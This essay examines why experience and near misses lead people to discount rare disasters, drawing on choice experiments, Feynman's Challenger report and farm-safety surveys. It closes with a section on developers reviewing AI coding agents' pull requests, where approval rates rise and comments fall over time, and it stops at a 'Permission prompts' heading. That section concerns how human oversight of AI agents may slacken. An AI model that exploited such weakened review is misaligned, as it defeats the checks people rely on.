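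A pooled rate may also hide large differences between sites. If 99 sites have almost no risk and one has a risk of 1 in 1,000 per exposure, the average is about 1 in 100,000, and a worker at the bad site who relies on that average will underestimate his danger a hundredfold. A worker's own safe record can help show which kind of site he is at. If he starts with a 1 in 100 chance of being at the bad site, 5,000 safe exposures at his site should reduce that chance to about 1 in 15,000.

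## Why does experience lead people to discount rare disasters?

A worker's long safe record does not rule out a disaster, but experiments on choice suggest that people often fail to allow for one. People who learn about a gamble by trying it many times tend to choose as if its rare outcome were less likely than it is, which psychologists call underweighting. People who read the probabilities of the same gamble tend to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it is.

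Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, use a childhood vaccine to illustrate the difference between decisions from description and decisions from experience. A parent can read that the vaccine causes high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and seizures in about 1 in 14,000. A doctor knows the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children and rarely seen either side effect. The parent decides from description, and the doctor partly from experience, so they may disagree about the vaccine even though both have the facts right.

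### The same gamble, described and experienced

In a 1979 study by Kahneman and Tversky, only 20 per cent of people preferred an 80 per cent chance of winning 4 units of money to a guaranteed 3, although the gamble is worth 3.2 on average. Their prospect theory explains such choices by assuming that people give too much weight to small stated probabilities, here the 20 per cent chance of winning nothing.

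In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) studied how people choose when they know only the results of their own earlier choices. Participants repeatedly chose between two unmarked buttons and learned about each one only from its payoffs. Hertwig and colleagues report that 63 per cent now chose the gamble over the certain 3.

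Choices between losses are closer to a workplace hazard. In another of Barron and Erev's tasks, participants always lost 3 points if they pressed one button, while the other lost them 32 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The second button was slightly worse on average, but participants chose it in 60 per cent of 400 rounds. When the same numbers were gains, they chose it in only 28 per cent. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, point out that both results could occur because people seek risk when facing losses and avoid it when facing gains. That could not explain the results of two further tasks, in which people chose a 90 per cent chance of winning 10 over a certain 9 in 56 per cent of rounds, but a 90 per cent chance of losing 10 over a certain loss of 9 in only 37 per cent. All four results would fit if people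 treated the one-in-ten outcome as less likely than it was.

Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, Barron and Erev's learned from experience and made hundreds of choices. Hertwig and colleagues separated these two differences. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, each of whom answered three. Half the students read the probabilities. The others clicked on the two buttons as often as they liked, with no money at stake, and then made a single choice for real money. The table shows the four problems in which one option was certain.

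| Certain option | Gamble | Chose gamble after reading | Chose gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. Only 25 students answered each version of a problem, so the individual percentages are imprecise, but every difference was in the direction that underweighting predicts, and five of the six were statistically significant. Direct experience therefore produced the effect even without repeated choices.

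These percentages show how many people favoured the gamble, but they don't measure how badly people misjudged it. A 10 per cent chance of losing 32 is an average loss of 3.2, so someone who cares only about averages should prefer the certain loss of 3. If they treated the chance as 9 per cent, the average loss would seem to be 2.88, and they should choose the gamble instead. Slight underweighting can therefore change many people's choices when two options are almost equally good. If wearing a harness is worth a hundred times the trouble of clipping it on, a roofer would have to underweight the chance of a fall far more heavily before he left it off.

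### The size of the gap

Later studies found a smaller difference on average. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) covers 45,239 decisions from experience and 31,353 from description, all from studies in which people sampled the options before making one choice. Where the two kinds of decision could be compared directly, they differed by 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers scored them. The gap was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets on one measure and 29 of 35 on the other.

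The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on one measure and was much smaller on the other.

The gap is widest when people choose between a small certain loss and the risk of a rare large one. Taking a precaution often looks like that choice, but few precautions remove a risk entirely. A roofer whose harness prevents nine serious falls in ten is choosing between two risky options, so the laboratory results might predict a weaker effect. Whether they do probably depends on whether he thinks the harness removes the risk or only reduces it.

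### Samples that miss the event

Wulff and colleagues say the largest cause of the gap is that people stop sampling too early. Participants who could stop when they liked typically drew about 20 times in total, or 14 times if one option had a certain outcome. In 36 per cent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome.

Suppose a task has a 1 in 100 chance of going badly wrong each time, and 1,000 workers each do it 20 times. Each worker has an 82 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing no accident. About 818 workers will see none, 165 will see one and 17 will see more than one. Those who see one will have experienced an accident rate of 1 in 20, five times the true risk, but the average rate across all the workers will still be 1 in 100. If workers judge the risk only by what they have seen, a survey that reported only their average estimate could make the crew's judgement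 look accurate, even though the four out of five who had seen no accident worked as if there were no danger.

The students in Haifa behaved much like this. Twenty-five of them sampled a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Twelve saw the loss less than 10 per cent of the time, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least 10 per cent of the time, only six did.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute about why people who learn from experience discount rare events more than people who are told the odds. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains the difference, in which case the two groups need not be weighting rare events differently. On this account, people who learn from experience respond to the outcomes they saw, but most of them saw too few disasters and mistakenly treat a short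 record as complete.

Fear may affect how much people sample. Wulff and colleagues list two experiments by Frey and co-workers in which fearful participants drew about 45 samples, while happy participants drew 28 in one experiment and 6 in the other. If fear has a similar effect at work, a roofer who has lost his fear might inspect fewer anchor points and so find fewer rusted ones. Losing his fear would then also distort what he learns. In work by Lejarraga and co-workers, people also sampled less with practice, drawing about 25 times for their first problem and 9 times for their thirtieth.

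### Recent outcomes

More experience should correct these errors, but only if people use their whole record. A 1 in 100 event is missing from 82 per cent of samples of 20, 37 per cent of samples of 100 and 5 per cent of samples of 300. A veteran who judges by the last 20 occasions therefore has the same 82 per cent chance of having no accident in mind as a newcomer who has worked only 20.

Hertwig and colleagues tested whether recent outcomes counted for more by splitting each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The later half correctly predicted 75 per cent of the final choices and the earlier half 59 per cent, which suggests that they did. Other results are mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found an effect of recent outcomes, nine found none and two found that early outcomes mattered more.

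The effect also depended on whether participants could decide when to stop drawing. Someone who draws until one option looks clearly better will tend to stop after a run of results in its favour, so his last few draws would match his choice even if he had weighed every draw equally. This may partly explain the Haifa result, which is therefore weaker evidence of short memories than it first appears.

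### Underweighting after full sampling

Wulff and colleagues tested whether small samples explain the whole gap by picking out 3,681 cases in which the frequency a person had seen was within a tenth of the true probability. The gap persisted in these cases, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough of them to analyse separately. Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, still found gaps of 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8.

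Something besides missing the event must therefore contribute. People may give a rare outcome too little weight even when they have seen it as often as expected from its probability. This is hard to observe directly, because people with accurate samples may differ from the rest and could still be relying on their most recent draws. Wulff and colleagues found signs of different weighting when people chose between a risky and a safe option, so the explanation is plausible, but it has weaker support than the effect of small samples.

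Disasters like the chemical plant's explosion are so rare that most workers never experience one. That is enough to explain why experience doesn't alarm them, so other explanations hardly matter.

### Overestimating a disaster and still risking it

Barron and Yechiam found that experience can make people act as if a disaster were unlikely without lowering their stated estimates of its likelihood. They had 24 students choose 100 times between a button that always lost 3 points and one that had a 15 per cent chance of losing 20, so the average loss was the same. After every round the students saw the results of both buttons, so they saw every large loss whichever button they chose. From round 51 onwards they also estimated the chance that the next press of the risky button would lose 20 points.

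The students estimated the chance of the large loss at 27 per cent on average, when the rate they had seen was about 16 per cent. Yet they chose the risky button 80 per cent of the time in the same rounds. Their own estimate implied an average loss of 5.4 points a round from that button, nearly twice the certain loss. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the large loss and chose as if it were less likely than it was.

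The finding held in a longer experiment with 40 students, who estimated the chance of the rare outcome at 22 per cent when it was 15 per cent, yet took the risk in 81 per cent of the later rounds. A love of gambling does not explain these choices, because another group of students chose the gamble only 23 per cent of the time when Barron and Yechiam made the rare outcome a large win. That group also overestimated the outcome's probability, at 21 per cent.

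Barron and Yechiam suggest that people use different processes to estimate a risk and to decide whether to take it. Rare events are memorable, which raises estimates. Random error can also raise them, because someone who has seen a 15 per cent rate can overestimate it by 30 points but cannot underestimate it by that much. Choices seem to depend on a few remembered outcomes, most of which are not disasters. Even so, in the 40-student experiment, those who gave higher estimates took the risk less often (a correlation of −0.48).

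They also asked 85 Israeli students in 2002 about a recent 700-day period in which suicide bombings had occurred on 71 days. One group rated how cautious they felt on different days, from 1 (much less than usual) to 5 (much more than usual). Their average was 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day with no attack. A second group rated the chance of another attack on a similar scale, and their average was 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day with no attack. People apparently felt more cautious when they thought the danger had fallen. However, the students were recalling their reactions, and no one answered both sets of questions.

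These results complicate the claim that familiarity lowers perceived risk. A veteran who has stopped clipping on his harness might still sincerely rate the danger as high on a questionnaire. The mixed results from surveys of builders and miners therefore do not rule out a change in behaviour. However, 15 per cent is a high rate for an accident, and people may not overestimate a disaster they have never seen.

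### Precautions and disaster reports

In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) had participants operate a simulated computer system for 20 periods of ten rounds each. Participants could update the system to remove the risk of a security failure that would lose them 100 points. In one version, each update used up 10 points, so updating was worthwhile on average if it removed more than a 1 in 10 chance of failure. Most updates would still seem wasted to someone looking back over a few periods, because nothing would have gone wrong without them. Telling participants about automatic updates made them update less by hand, but the researchers report that experience eliminated this effect.

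In *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, Zohar and Erev (2006) argue that workers give too little weight to outcomes that are delayed, rare or uncertain, or that fall on other people. They use this to explain why safe conduct in routine work, such as wearing gloves and goggles, depends largely on pressure and rewards from supervisors, when one might expect self-preservation to be enough. After comparing effective and ineffective safety programmes, they conclude that the best remedy is to reward safe conduct often and immediately, with something the worker values.

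This is good practical advice, but the success of rewards is weak evidence that workers underweight the risk. A bonus for wearing goggles should also persuade someone who judges the risk correctly but finds goggles uncomfortable. To show underweighting, researchers would have to find that workers skip precautions they would choose if they read the accident rate on paper.

Penalties can reduce safety when people have more than one way to be reckless. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave people repeated choices among one safe option and two risky ones, where the safe option was best on average. A moderate tax on the more attractive risky option improved safety, but too high a tax made it worse, perhaps because it pushed people to the other risky option. A foreman who fines roofers heavily for working unclipped might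 find them taking shortcuts with the ladder instead.

Telling people about disasters to make up for their limited experience can instead lead them to take more risk. The psychologist Ben Newell describes an experiment that found this in an article for the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2015). Participants, mostly students, chose where to live in each of 400 rounds and lost many points if a disaster struck them. One village was always safe but earned them few points. Another earned them more but had disasters in 10 rounds out of 100, each of which hit a small share of its homes. A third had disasters in only 1 round out of 100.

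The likely reason is that regular reports mostly confirm that nothing has happened. A resident of the third village who checked the news after every round would see roughly 99 quiet rounds for each disaster. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, likewise report that people underweight rare events more when they receive summaries repeatedly. Newell recommends giving people totals over long periods, such as ten floods in fifty years. By that reasoning, a factory sign that counts the days since the last accident could make workers calmer each day, while a list of every serious accident since the factory opened might not.

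### Avoidance after a bad outcome

Experience can also make people too afraid. *Description- versus experience-based choice* explains that in some experiments people see only the result of the option they chose, while in others they also see what the other option would have paid. Work is usually more like the first kind. A worker who stops using a machine after an injury no longer finds out how often it runs safely.

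Suppose 1,000 workers try a new hoist that has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a painful jolt on each use, and each worker stops using it for good after the first jolt. By the twentieth use, 182 will have stopped. In their experience the hoist jolts at least 1 time in 20, and they won't learn that it is safer than that because they no longer use it. The other 818 have never felt a jolt and may think the hoist harmless, but they can still find out otherwise. If the accident is survivable, further use therefore tends to correct workers who underestimate the danger, while those who overestimate it can stay wrong because they avoid the hoist.

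Few people are likely to react so strongly to a single minor mishap. The students in Barron and Yechiam's study chose the risky button in 56 per cent of rounds immediately after it produced a large loss, down from 77 per cent after rounds without one. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues analysed seven experiments with simulated disasters and 841 participants. Single large disasters made people more likely to move away than repeated small ones did, even though the overall risk was the same.

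### From the laboratory to the workplace

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. A loss of 32 points in the Haifa experiment was 64 cents, and a large loss in Barron and Yechiam's first experiment was about 4 cents. People may take more care when they could lose a hand. Higher stakes do seem to make people search more. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues review, raising the payments tenfold increased the typical number of draws from 11 to 33. But a gap of 13 percentage points remained, and even the higher stakes were far less serious than an injury.

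Workers probably discount fatal accidents even more than the students in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment discounted rare losses, because fatal accidents are much rarer. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of up to 20 per cent as rare, but fatal accidents at work are thousands of times less common. Workers are therefore much more likely than the students to have seen no disaster at all. A student who lost 32 points could also remember the loss when making the next choice, while no one still working on a roof has had a fatal fall.

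Unlike the participants, workers also learn about hazards from training, warning signs and colleagues' stories. A newcomer may start with a description of the hazard and then gain experience day by day, so description and experience are less separate on a building site than in the laboratory. Even so, the experiment with the villages suggests that information will not reliably cancel the effect of uneventful days.

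People doing routine work may not be choosing to take risks. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, says that they rarely think about accidents in advance, and that "they run risks, but they do not take them". A roofer who forgets his harness has not weighed a fall against a minute's delay, so a theory about how people weigh outcomes may not describe him. It could still explain how he acquired the habit of working without it, if he once skipped the harness deliberately and nothing happened.

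Experience probably leads people to discount rare disasters at work too, because small samples would leave them out there as well, but the laboratory percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect. A field study could measure it by recording how often new roofers clip on their harnesses during their first year and asking them every month how likely a fall is without one. If they clip on less while their estimates stay the same, underweighting is a good explanation, though fading fear could produce the same result. Observing the roofers after a holiday would help distinguish the two, since fear should partly return after a break, while underweighting should not change.

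## What do near misses and accidents do to the sense of danger?

Most workers never see a disaster, but many see one nearly happen. For example, a crane might drop a steel beam where a man was standing a minute earlier, or leaking gas might disperse before it reaches a flame. A near miss like this may be the best warning a worker ever gets, because it shows, without anyone being hurt, that an accident can happen. But since everyone goes home safe, he may count it as one more day on which nothing went wrong.

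Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. They exclude disasters averted by heroic last-minute effort. Luck matters to the definition because people may not be lucky the next time.

### What a near miss should teach

A falling beam injures someone only if the load slips and someone is underneath. The risk of injury is therefore the chance of a slip multiplied by the chance that a slip hurts someone. A harmless slip is a reason to raise the estimate of the first chance, but it may also be a reason to lower the estimate of the second.

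Suppose a crane operator starts out thinking that 1 lift in 1,000 will slip and that half of all slips injure someone. He holds the first belief as firmly as if he had seen one slip in 1,000 lifts, and the second as firmly as if he had seen one injury in two slips. He then makes 1,000 lifts and adds the results to these imaginary records.

| Stage | Chance of a slip | Chance that a slip injures someone | Risk of injury per lift |
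|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1,000 lifts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| After 1,000 lifts with no slips | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| After 1,000 lifts with one harmless slip | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3,000 |

An operator who has had a near miss should therefore rate the danger lower than he did when he started, but a third higher than a colleague with a clean record does.

The answer changes if he already knows some of these numbers. If he knows from industry records exactly how often loads slip, a harmless slip is evidence only about how often a slip injures someone, and it should reassure him. If he knows instead that someone is under the load half the time, and that this time the man had just gone to lunch, he learns nothing new about that from the slip. His estimate should then be 1 in 2,000, twice that of the colleague with the clean record. If he knows both numbers,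 the near miss should not change his estimate.

A calm reaction to a near miss can be reasonable. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, a paper on winter storms, cites a study of aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to assume that later threats would also be limited. This is called normalization bias in the study. But a house's survival in the main shock is evidence that it can withstand aftershocks, which are usually weaker. The residents would have been wrong to relax if the main shock had weakened the house without leaving visible damage.

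### Experiments on near misses

People tend to treat a near miss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups gave the manager similar ratings for the near miss and the success, but significantly different ones for the failure. Only luck separates a near miss from a failure, so both groups made the mistake of judging the manager largely by the outcome.

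Psychologists call this error outcome bias. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports on research suggesting that the bias also distorts how pilots judge close calls. A pilot who flies into bad weather and lands safely may decide that continuing was a good decision, although he would call the same decision reckless if another pilot had made it and crashed.

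In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether information about near misses changes what people do next. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often because the situation felt safer to them.

The researchers considered whether these participants were simply learning, as the crane operator does when he updates his record. They concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggest that the feeling comes from quick associations and the estimate from following rules. Barron and Yechiam similarly found that students overestimated the chance of a large loss and took the risk anyway. A fall in the feeling of risk alone is better evidence of bias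 than a fall in both measures would be, because a person who has learned that failure is unlikely should also give a lower probability. The estimates could still have fallen slightly, though.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extend the argument to people at home. They propose that hearing about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of a hazard's risk, so that they take fewer precautions.

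The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger in later situations and made riskier choices. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions, which countered the usual effect of near misses. The pattern held for household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise in the hazards.

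A foreman could log the same accident as "Beam fell, no injuries" or as "Beam fell where Tom had been standing a minute earlier." A crew that reads the second version will probably be more careful. If they didn't know where Tom had been standing, they have good reason to react, because they have learned how close the beam came to hitting him. If they already knew, the second version gives them no new evidence, so a change in their behaviour would be hard to explain as learning.

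AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by an American association of workplace health specialists, explains the difference in terms of "resilient" near misses, in which people did a good job of preventing the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, in which they were just lucky. It treats these more as ways of seeing an event than as kinds of event, and a single event can often support both views. If a guardrail stops a roofer who has slipped, the rail worked, but he still slipped. To know which view is right, someone has to find out what stopped the accident and whether it would do so again.

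AIHA also overstates the evidence when it describes the research as "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people far more often than they alarm them. Surveys of farmers have found effects in both directions, and the experiments show that changing how people interpret a near miss can reverse their usual reaction. Participants in experiments also mostly read about hazards, whereas a man who has felt a beam land behind him may realize without being told that it nearly killed him.

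### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he argues that NASA had already had warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings and leaked past some of the seals, although the design allowed for neither.

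The damage to the rings varied between flights and joints, and nobody fully understood why. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and officials took this as evidence that they could accept the same fault again. Feynman compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. In terms of the crane example, officials saw each safe return as proof that a damaged ring would hold, and paid too little attention to the repeated damage.

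When officials discussed whether Challenger could fly, they even treated earlier O-ring damage as evidence of a safety margin. On flight 51-C, an O-ring had eroded to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman rejects this use of the term because the O-rings were not designed to erode at all. If engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, it has a safety factor of three. But if ordinary traffic then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

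NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but it was based on a curve fitted to data, not on an understanding of the process. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so if the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two thirds would have been unsurprising. A further 50 per cent error, perhaps because the gas stream was stronger than expected, would have taken the erosion to the full radius at which the ring failed.

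After a disaster, anyone can find warnings that people ignored, while similar warnings before successful flights attract less attention. Feynman partly addresses this problem by examining the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He found that the safety rules for the engines had loosened too.

The original rule seems to have been that NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. In one fuel pump, the earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so the rule would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Officials defended this by pointing to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that ran at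 least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some later tests found cracks after 1,150 seconds.

Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman concedes that they may have been right to treat the cracks as a maintenance problem, because inspectors could replace a cracked blade before it broke. But he objects that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough for that. A standard can therefore weaken through a series of reasonable-sounding steps, without anyone deciding to accept a much larger risk.

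### Who thought the shuttle was dangerous

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers worked with the shuttle daily, so their higher estimate counts against the idea that daily contact with a hazard makes people underrate it.

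The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger were too few to justify the managers' confidence. At the engineers' figure of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent, compared with almost 100 per cent at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The safe record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

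The managers could also consult a much larger record, of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found that 121 of them had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the figures came from unmanned rockets and that the chance of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

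The engineers' higher figure is good evidence that closeness to a hazard doesn't always make people calm, but estimates for the main engines alone make the evidence less clear.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
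| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers, who presumably knew the engine best, estimated a risk of failure at least 100 times lower than the outside adviser did. Feynman thought the risk was no lower than 1 in 500, even without counting known problems. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 500 missions of running for one engine.

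Contact with the hardware therefore does not explain the order of these estimates. The manufacturer's engineers may have been proud of their engine or had commercial reasons to defend it, and managers needed the shuttle to look reliable. Feynman leaves open whether the managers' figure was meant for NASA or for the public, so they may not all have believed it. The accident could also have raised the engineers' estimates, since he interviewed them afterward. Still, the engineers at Marshall reported to managers whose estimate was more than 300 times lower than their own, and it is hard to see how years of contact with the engines could have made the managers less worried than the engineers.

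Working engineers can learn more than people who see only whether a mission succeeded, because cracks and eroded rings can teach them as well as disasters. But an organisation has to notice these problems first. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, on two decades of problems during unmanned NASA flights. People were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency emphasised safety over other goals. A fall in near-miss reports may therefore reflect inattention, although managers could easily mistake it for progress.

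### How long concern lasts after an accident

An accident is less ambiguous than a near miss, but it doesn't always make people more careful. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper about agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier research on farmers. In several studies, farmers who had been injured came to see more danger. Other studies suggest that a minor injury can lead farmers to take more risks.

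Near misses also affect farmers in different ways. Some become more averse to risk, while others come to think that a severe injury is less likely and that they could control a similar situation. The review cites the same three studies for both results, so reactions may vary within a single study. Young farmers may be especially likely to feel reassured, because they have more near misses and fewer severe injuries.

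Surveys that compare injured and uninjured workers can also miss a real change in the sense of danger. Suppose careless farmers at first rate the danger of their work at 4 out of 10 and careful farmers rate it at 6. If only the careless farmers are then injured, and each injury raises the victim's rating to 6, both groups will give the same rating. A researcher who surveyed them only after the injuries would conclude that injuries had no effect.

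People's feelings about a danger and their estimates of the risk may also respond differently, as they seemed to among the Israeli students asked about suicide bombings. Accidents in virtual reality made road workers more watchful, but the researchers followed the workers for only a week.

*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* offers some evidence that farmers' concern after a near miss weakens over time. This could be habituation, but a worker who learns correctly from each day's results should also become calmer again. Suppose a worker's estimate of the risk of a flash fire is equivalent to one fire in 5,100 valve openings. A fire that burns a colleague makes it two in 5,101, which almost exactly doubles his estimate. If he makes 100 safe openings a week, he should need about a year to return to his old estimate. If he is calm again after two weeks, he has probably forgotten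 some of the evidence. He is ignoring evidence if he is still as worried as ever after five years without another fire.

A newcomer with a shorter record might have an estimate equivalent to one fire in 200 openings. A fire roughly doubles his estimate too, but it should return to its earlier level after about 200 more safe openings, or two weeks. Learning therefore predicts that concern will last longer in workers with long safe records. Habituation suggests the opposite, because a response fades faster after several rounds of fading and recovery, and a veteran has probably been through more of these rounds. Researchers could test this by asking newcomers and veterans at the same plant to rate the danger every month after an accident.

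They would also need to record what the plant changed after the fire. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint before it flew the shuttle again, so engineers had good reason to worry less about the O-rings. If a plant has only put up a warning poster, its workers have little reason to feel safer a month after the fire than the day after it.

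## Do engineers who use AI every day become less careful with it?

Software developers leave better records of their behaviour than builders or miners do. Many now work with coding agents, AI systems that write code, run commands and edit files. The software can log each time a developer approves or rejects an agent's work, with the date, so researchers can follow the same person for months. Most surveys of builders and miners did not do this.

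Wu, Wermke and colleagues report in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that 31 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used coding agents, rising to 59 per cent in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Developers check these agents at two main points. While an agent is working, they may see permission prompts, where they approve or refuse actions such as running a command or deleting a file. When the code is finished, the agent may submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. A careless review can let a fault into the software, but a careless approval can do immediate harm, such as deleting data, even if the finished code is perfect.

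### Reviews of AI-written code

The best evidence on whether individual reviewers change comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The reviews covered seven months of 2025 and came from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and split them at the midpoint. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1 per cent of the earlier reviews and 36.8 per cent of the later ones. The other reviews were not all rejections, since a reviewer can also ask for changes or just leave comments.

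The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001), but it was small compared with the differences between reviewers. About 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent less approving, and 20 per cent did not change. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so one extra approval in the later half would raise that person's rate by about 12 percentage points. The average is therefore much more informative than any one reviewer's change.

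Yu and colleagues also pooled the reviews and sorted them into ten groups by the reviewer's experience with agents' code. The approval rate was 27.9 per cent in the least experienced group and 42.4 per cent in the most experienced, a gap of 14.5 points. This gap is larger than the 6.7-point rise mostly because it compares the two ends of a trend instead of its two halves. If approvals rise steadily, the gap between the first and last tenths should be 1.8 times the gap between the halves, or about 12 points.

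The rest of the gap may partly reflect who reviews most. Suppose 90 occasional reviewers each make 10 reviews and approve 20 per cent of the time, 10 busy reviewers each make 100 and approve 50 per cent of the time, and nobody's approval rate changes. The rate for everyone's first ten reviews is 23 per cent, but the rate for later reviews is 50 per cent because they all come from the busy group. Yu and colleagues do not make clear whether they grouped reviews by how many the person had already done, as in this example, or divided each person's own reviews into tenths. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), reports almost the same gap using only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, so the larger figure may not apply to people who review less.

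Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth and 0.79 in the last, a drop of 22 per cent. Comments fell by 0.48 per review among people whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points, but did not fall among those whose approval rate barely moved. Yu and colleagues argue that this favours habituation as the explanation, because a reviewer who had sensibly come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

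But the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read, because even a reviewer who reads every line will find fewer faults in better code and so write less. The follow-up also found that the comments reviewers did write stayed about 17.5 words long, mentioned specific pieces of code as often and were about as likely to ask for a change. Reviewers who were skimming might be expected to write shorter and vaguer comments, so this is some evidence against a general loss of care.

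Reviewers had not become more lenient towards all code. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 37.8 per cent for human-written code and 30.7 per cent for agents' code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, and that for agents' code was about 10 points higher. Only 728 of the 1,851 people who reviewed human-written code also reviewed agents' code, so the two groups of reviewers only partly overlap.

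Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so the comparison does not rule out the possibility that the agents improved. Companies updated the agents during 2025, and if the agents' code got better while people's code did not, reviewers who stayed just as careful would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues reply that a reviewer's experience predicted approvals better than the calendar date did. But experience and date increase together for any one person, and a statistical model can barely separate them with 17 reviews. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, which makes it less likely that the agents had switched to easier work, but a change of the same length can contain fewer mistakes.

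Researchers could settle the question by showing reviewers code with a known fault. If the same people caught 60 per cent of such faults in their first month and 40 per cent in their sixth, they would have become less careful, however good the agents' other code was.

### Permission prompts

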